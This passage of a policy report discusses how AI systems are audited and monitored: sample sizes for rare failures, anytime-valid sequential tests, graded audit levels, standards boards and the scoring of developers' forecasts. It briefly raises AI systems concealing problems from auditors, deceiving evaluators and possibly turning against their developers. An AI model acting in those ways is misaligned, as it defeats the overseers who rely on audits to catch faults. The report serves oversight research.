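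n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000 replies

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The sample is large because failures are so rare. A sample of 235,000 replies contains only about 24 failures before the change and 47 after it. But 235,000 replies is less than 3% of one day's total, so a big company could run the check as often as it liked.

The doubling adds 1,000 failures a day. On average, a change happens halfway between two tests, and each test has a one-in-five chance of missing it:

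| Interval | Extra failures before the next test | Extra failures before detection, allowing for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 500 | 750 |
| Weekly | 3,500 | 5,250 |
| Monthly | 15,000 | 22,500 |
| Six months | 91,000 | 137,000 |

Whether 15,000 extra failures are tolerable depends on what each one does. If every test finds the problem and the company fixes it at once, the interval with the lowest total cost is:

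best interval = √(2 × cost of a test / (harmful changes per day × cost per day of each change))

If a test costs $10,000, a harmful change happens once every 100 days and each extra failure does $1 of damage, the best interval between tests is about 45 days. If each failure does $100 of damage, the interval falls to about four and a half days. Because of the square root, a failure that is 100 times as harmful justifies testing ten times as often. The formula is no use for harms that nobody should accept even once, such as help with a biological weapon. For those, the developer has to test each change before it reaches anyone.

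A small company with 10,000 replies a day would need more than three weeks of replies to fill one sample, and the same doubling would add only one failure a day. It would learn more from a smaller number of prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures.

### False alarms from repeated checks

Frequent testing has a statistical cost. If a weekly check has a 5% risk of reporting a change that hasn't happened, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

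1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

A developer who tracks 20 behaviours, as OpenAI did, would get about one false alarm a week. Staff who investigate a false alarm every week will probably start to ignore alarms.

A developer that plans to check one behaviour exactly 52 times can apply a stricter threshold each time. Keeping the yearly risk at 5% would raise the sample to about 515,000 replies. But auditors often decide during testing whether to test more cases, and which ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test, and stops when the result is significant, is certain to get a "significant" result eventually.

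Their paper, from May 2026, adapts "anytime-valid" methods, which remain reliable however often the auditor looks. The idea is to treat the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that its system answers at least 90% of questions correctly, and the auditor suspects the figure is 70%. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it after each answer:

- after a wrong answer, by 0.30 / 0.10 = 3
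- after a right answer, by 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78

If the system is right exactly 90% of the time, these bets break even on average, and if it does better, they lose money on average. So in either case, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the auditor checks after every answer and can stop at any time. If four of the first nine answers were wrong, the stake would grow to about $23, and the auditor could reject the claim immediately.

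The simple version works badly for a system that is fine at first and deteriorates later. After 100 answers with the promised ten errors, the stake would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a cent, and the test would take a long time to detect a new fault. Zhou and colleagues address this by dividing the dollar among bets that start at different times. They designed this for auditors who need a while to find a weakness, but it also suits a weakness that appears late.

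They tried the method on a language model that extracted facts, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. Its answers matched those of human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor that adjusted its testing after each result soon concentrated on the weak categories. In a separate test with simulated faults, an auditor that was told in advance where to look needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

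Audits that followed a fixed plan did worse and often passed faulty systems. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no such method can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has used up a preset search budget. An auditor can, however, report a failure early.

The faults in these experiments were common, affecting groups that made up at least 5% of cases. Anytime-valid methods prevent the false alarms that come from checking results repeatedly, but testing for rare failures still requires hundreds of thousands of replies.

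### Graded audits and standards boards

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI companies, so that readers can tell how much a favourable finding means:

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; mainly inputs and outputs | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
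| 2 | Months; some internal access, staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; full access, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At publication in January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

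The levels would make audit reports easier to interpret, but they measure confidence in the auditor's findings, not predictive validity. A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company ran its loneliness test exactly as described, even if the test doesn't predict who will become lonely. Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to check that tests reflect real use. They also cover some social harms, such as addiction to AI, but not slow structural ones, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

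Manheim and colleagues object to fixing any set of tests in advance. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and an image generator, so a standard written for the original product would soon have been inadequate. Published tests can also leak into training data, and a numerical limit encourages companies to get as close to it as they can. Manheim and colleagues would prefer a permanent board, like the one that sets American accounting standards, with members from industry, government, auditing and the public. The board would issue and keep revising guidance, while lawmakers decided what to require.

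They accept that a board would not by itself stop the industry from capturing the process. Constant revision also prevents anyone from comparing this year's results with last year's. For example, OpenAI never scored its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation so much in the meantime. A board could reduce this problem by keeping a few tests unchanged alongside the new ones.

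The two proposals also differ on what should happen when an auditor finds a fault. Brundage and colleagues would let the company fix it before the auditor publishes. Manheim and colleagues want the auditor to report it even if the company has fixed it, because a company that relies on auditors to find its faults has already failed to build a safe system. The second rule seems better, because a fault that the company missed is evidence that it may have missed others, even if it has fixed that one.

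### Conditions for using simulated societies

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, set stricter terms for one kind of evidence. They are concerned with officials who use populations of language-model agents to choose policies, but the same questions would arise if a regulator used one to decide on the release of an AI system. They propose three conditions:

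- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings.
- The people whom a simulation represents should help to design, check and interpret it.
- Somebody identifiable should answer for each important choice, and whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation.

Developers would also publish and update reports on how they built and validated a simulation and how people have used it.

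Part of the argument is that validation is unusually hard here, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government didn't choose. For marginalised groups, even the historical record may be misleading, because past discrimination shaped it. A simulation trained on it could reproduce the results of discrimination as if they were facts about how people behave. An accurate simulation has dangers too, since a government could use a model of immigrants' behaviour to plan deportations as well as services.

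The third condition is the easiest to defend, and it would improve almost any test in this field. The second is harder to apply. Luo and colleagues would count any difference between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the simulation, but members of a community can disagree with each other or misjudge how others will act. A developer with a few weeks before a release could hardly check its simulation against reports from every group that might use a chatbot. Leaving a group out, as Luo and colleagues suggest when validation isn't possible, is honest but means that nobody forecasts the harm to that group. A regulator could reasonably accept an unvalidated simulation as a reason to look for a harm, but not as evidence that the harm won't happen.

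### Independence, access and cost

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and eventually payment from some other source. Accountants have a rule of thumb that a client who supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees threatens its independence. A specialist auditor could hardly stay below that limit with so few frontier developers, since even five equal clients would each supply 20% of its fees. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as Apollo Research, and would gain business from the plan.

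Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. Their model is the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies, which was created after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Both the new body and the auditors would need to see the unpublished evidence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would benefit from refusing.

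Cost is a more serious objection for small developers. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $5 million. Most small companies would be exempt, because the proposal covers only general-purpose systems less than a year behind the best. A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model could rely on the model developer's audit for some risks, but it would still have to test its own product, because a safe model can become part of an unsafe product.

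Passing an audit can also do harm if it makes people less careful. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a three-week, level 1 audit: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that the system can't. The proposed remedy is a certificate that names the model version, settings and uses it covers and expires when any of them changes significantly, which would at least stop a company from advertising an outdated audit.

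### Weighting a test by its record

None of these standards directly rewards accurate tests. A regulator could reward accuracy by having developers publish forecasts before release, scoring those forecasts afterwards, and relying more on the methods that had produced accurate ones.

A regulator could apply such a rule through the safety margin. For GPT-5.4, the actual rate was at most twice OpenAI's forecast for 15 of the 20 behaviours, and at most four times the forecast for 19 of them. To cover 19 of 20 behaviours, the regulator could multiply OpenAI's next forecasts by four. If a behaviour's limit were 20 per 100,000 replies, a forecast of 5 would just pass and a forecast of 6 would fail. A developer whose record justified a margin of only 1.5 could pass with a forecast of 13, so it would have a commercial reason to forecast well. One release is far too short a record, especially as a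 single fault in the simulation can distort many forecasts at once. Developers with no record could start with a large standard margin.

The choice of score matters too. Williams and colleagues used:

penalty = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures in N replies. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the rate they believe. But if 20 failures occur in 100,000 replies, a forecast of 10 adds 3.9 points to the penalty for a perfect forecast, while a forecast of 40 adds 6.1. A developer therefore gets a larger penalty for forecasting double the true rate than for forecasting half of it, although a regulator would usually worry more about the forecast that was too low.

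Chan warns in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that penalising underestimates of danger more heavily than overestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate the danger. A regulator could avoid this by penalising both errors equally and adding caution through the margin. Chan also suggests comparing a developer's predictions with those of outsiders who know only basic facts about the model. Without such a comparison, a developer could build a good record by predicting behaviours that rarely change. Overall, OpenAI's replays did not predict better than an assumption of no change, so they would have been given little extra weight so far.

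Chan, of the research organisation GovAI, proposed in 2024 a version of this rule that a regulator could apply before release. The regulator would write new tests related to the ones a developer had already run, and ask the developer to predict the results without access to the model. If the predictions were little better than guesses, the regulator could demand more testing, closer monitoring or a delay. Accurate predictions, though, would show only that the developer can predict the results of other tests, which may be poor guides to real use. Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be simpler.

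Others have suggested applying the idea during training. Manheim and colleagues want developers to state beforehand what a model will be able to do. An online proposal, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, suggests requiring developers to pass a prediction test at regular points before they continue. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow published descriptions of their intended behavior. Such reports would give outsiders more outcomes to compare with forecasts.

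OpenAI has come closest, by registering forecasts for GPT-5.4 and publishing the misses. Anthropic has compared forecasts of rare behaviours with measurements, but only in research, not as a record of its releases. The EU's Code only asks companies to consider past accuracy when they set a safety margin.

A good forecasting record might not carry over to the cases that matter most. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* objects that it is unclear why someone who can predict a model's behaviour on ordinary tasks could also predict whether it will one day turn against its developers. A good record should therefore earn credit only for similar behaviours. For example, years of accurate forecasts about invented tool results should not reduce the margin for help with weapons.

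The rule would also bias the evidence about forecast accuracy, because nobody can score a forecast for a model that the regulator blocks. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 25 per 100,000, the limit is 20, and the forecast is equally likely to be half or double the true rate. The regulator blocks the model if the forecast is 50 and approves it if the forecast is 12.5. Every approved model of this kind will then fail twice as often as forecast, even though the method overestimates as often as it underestimates. Scoring forecasts against a company's internal use or a small first release would provide some outcomes for models that never reach the general public.
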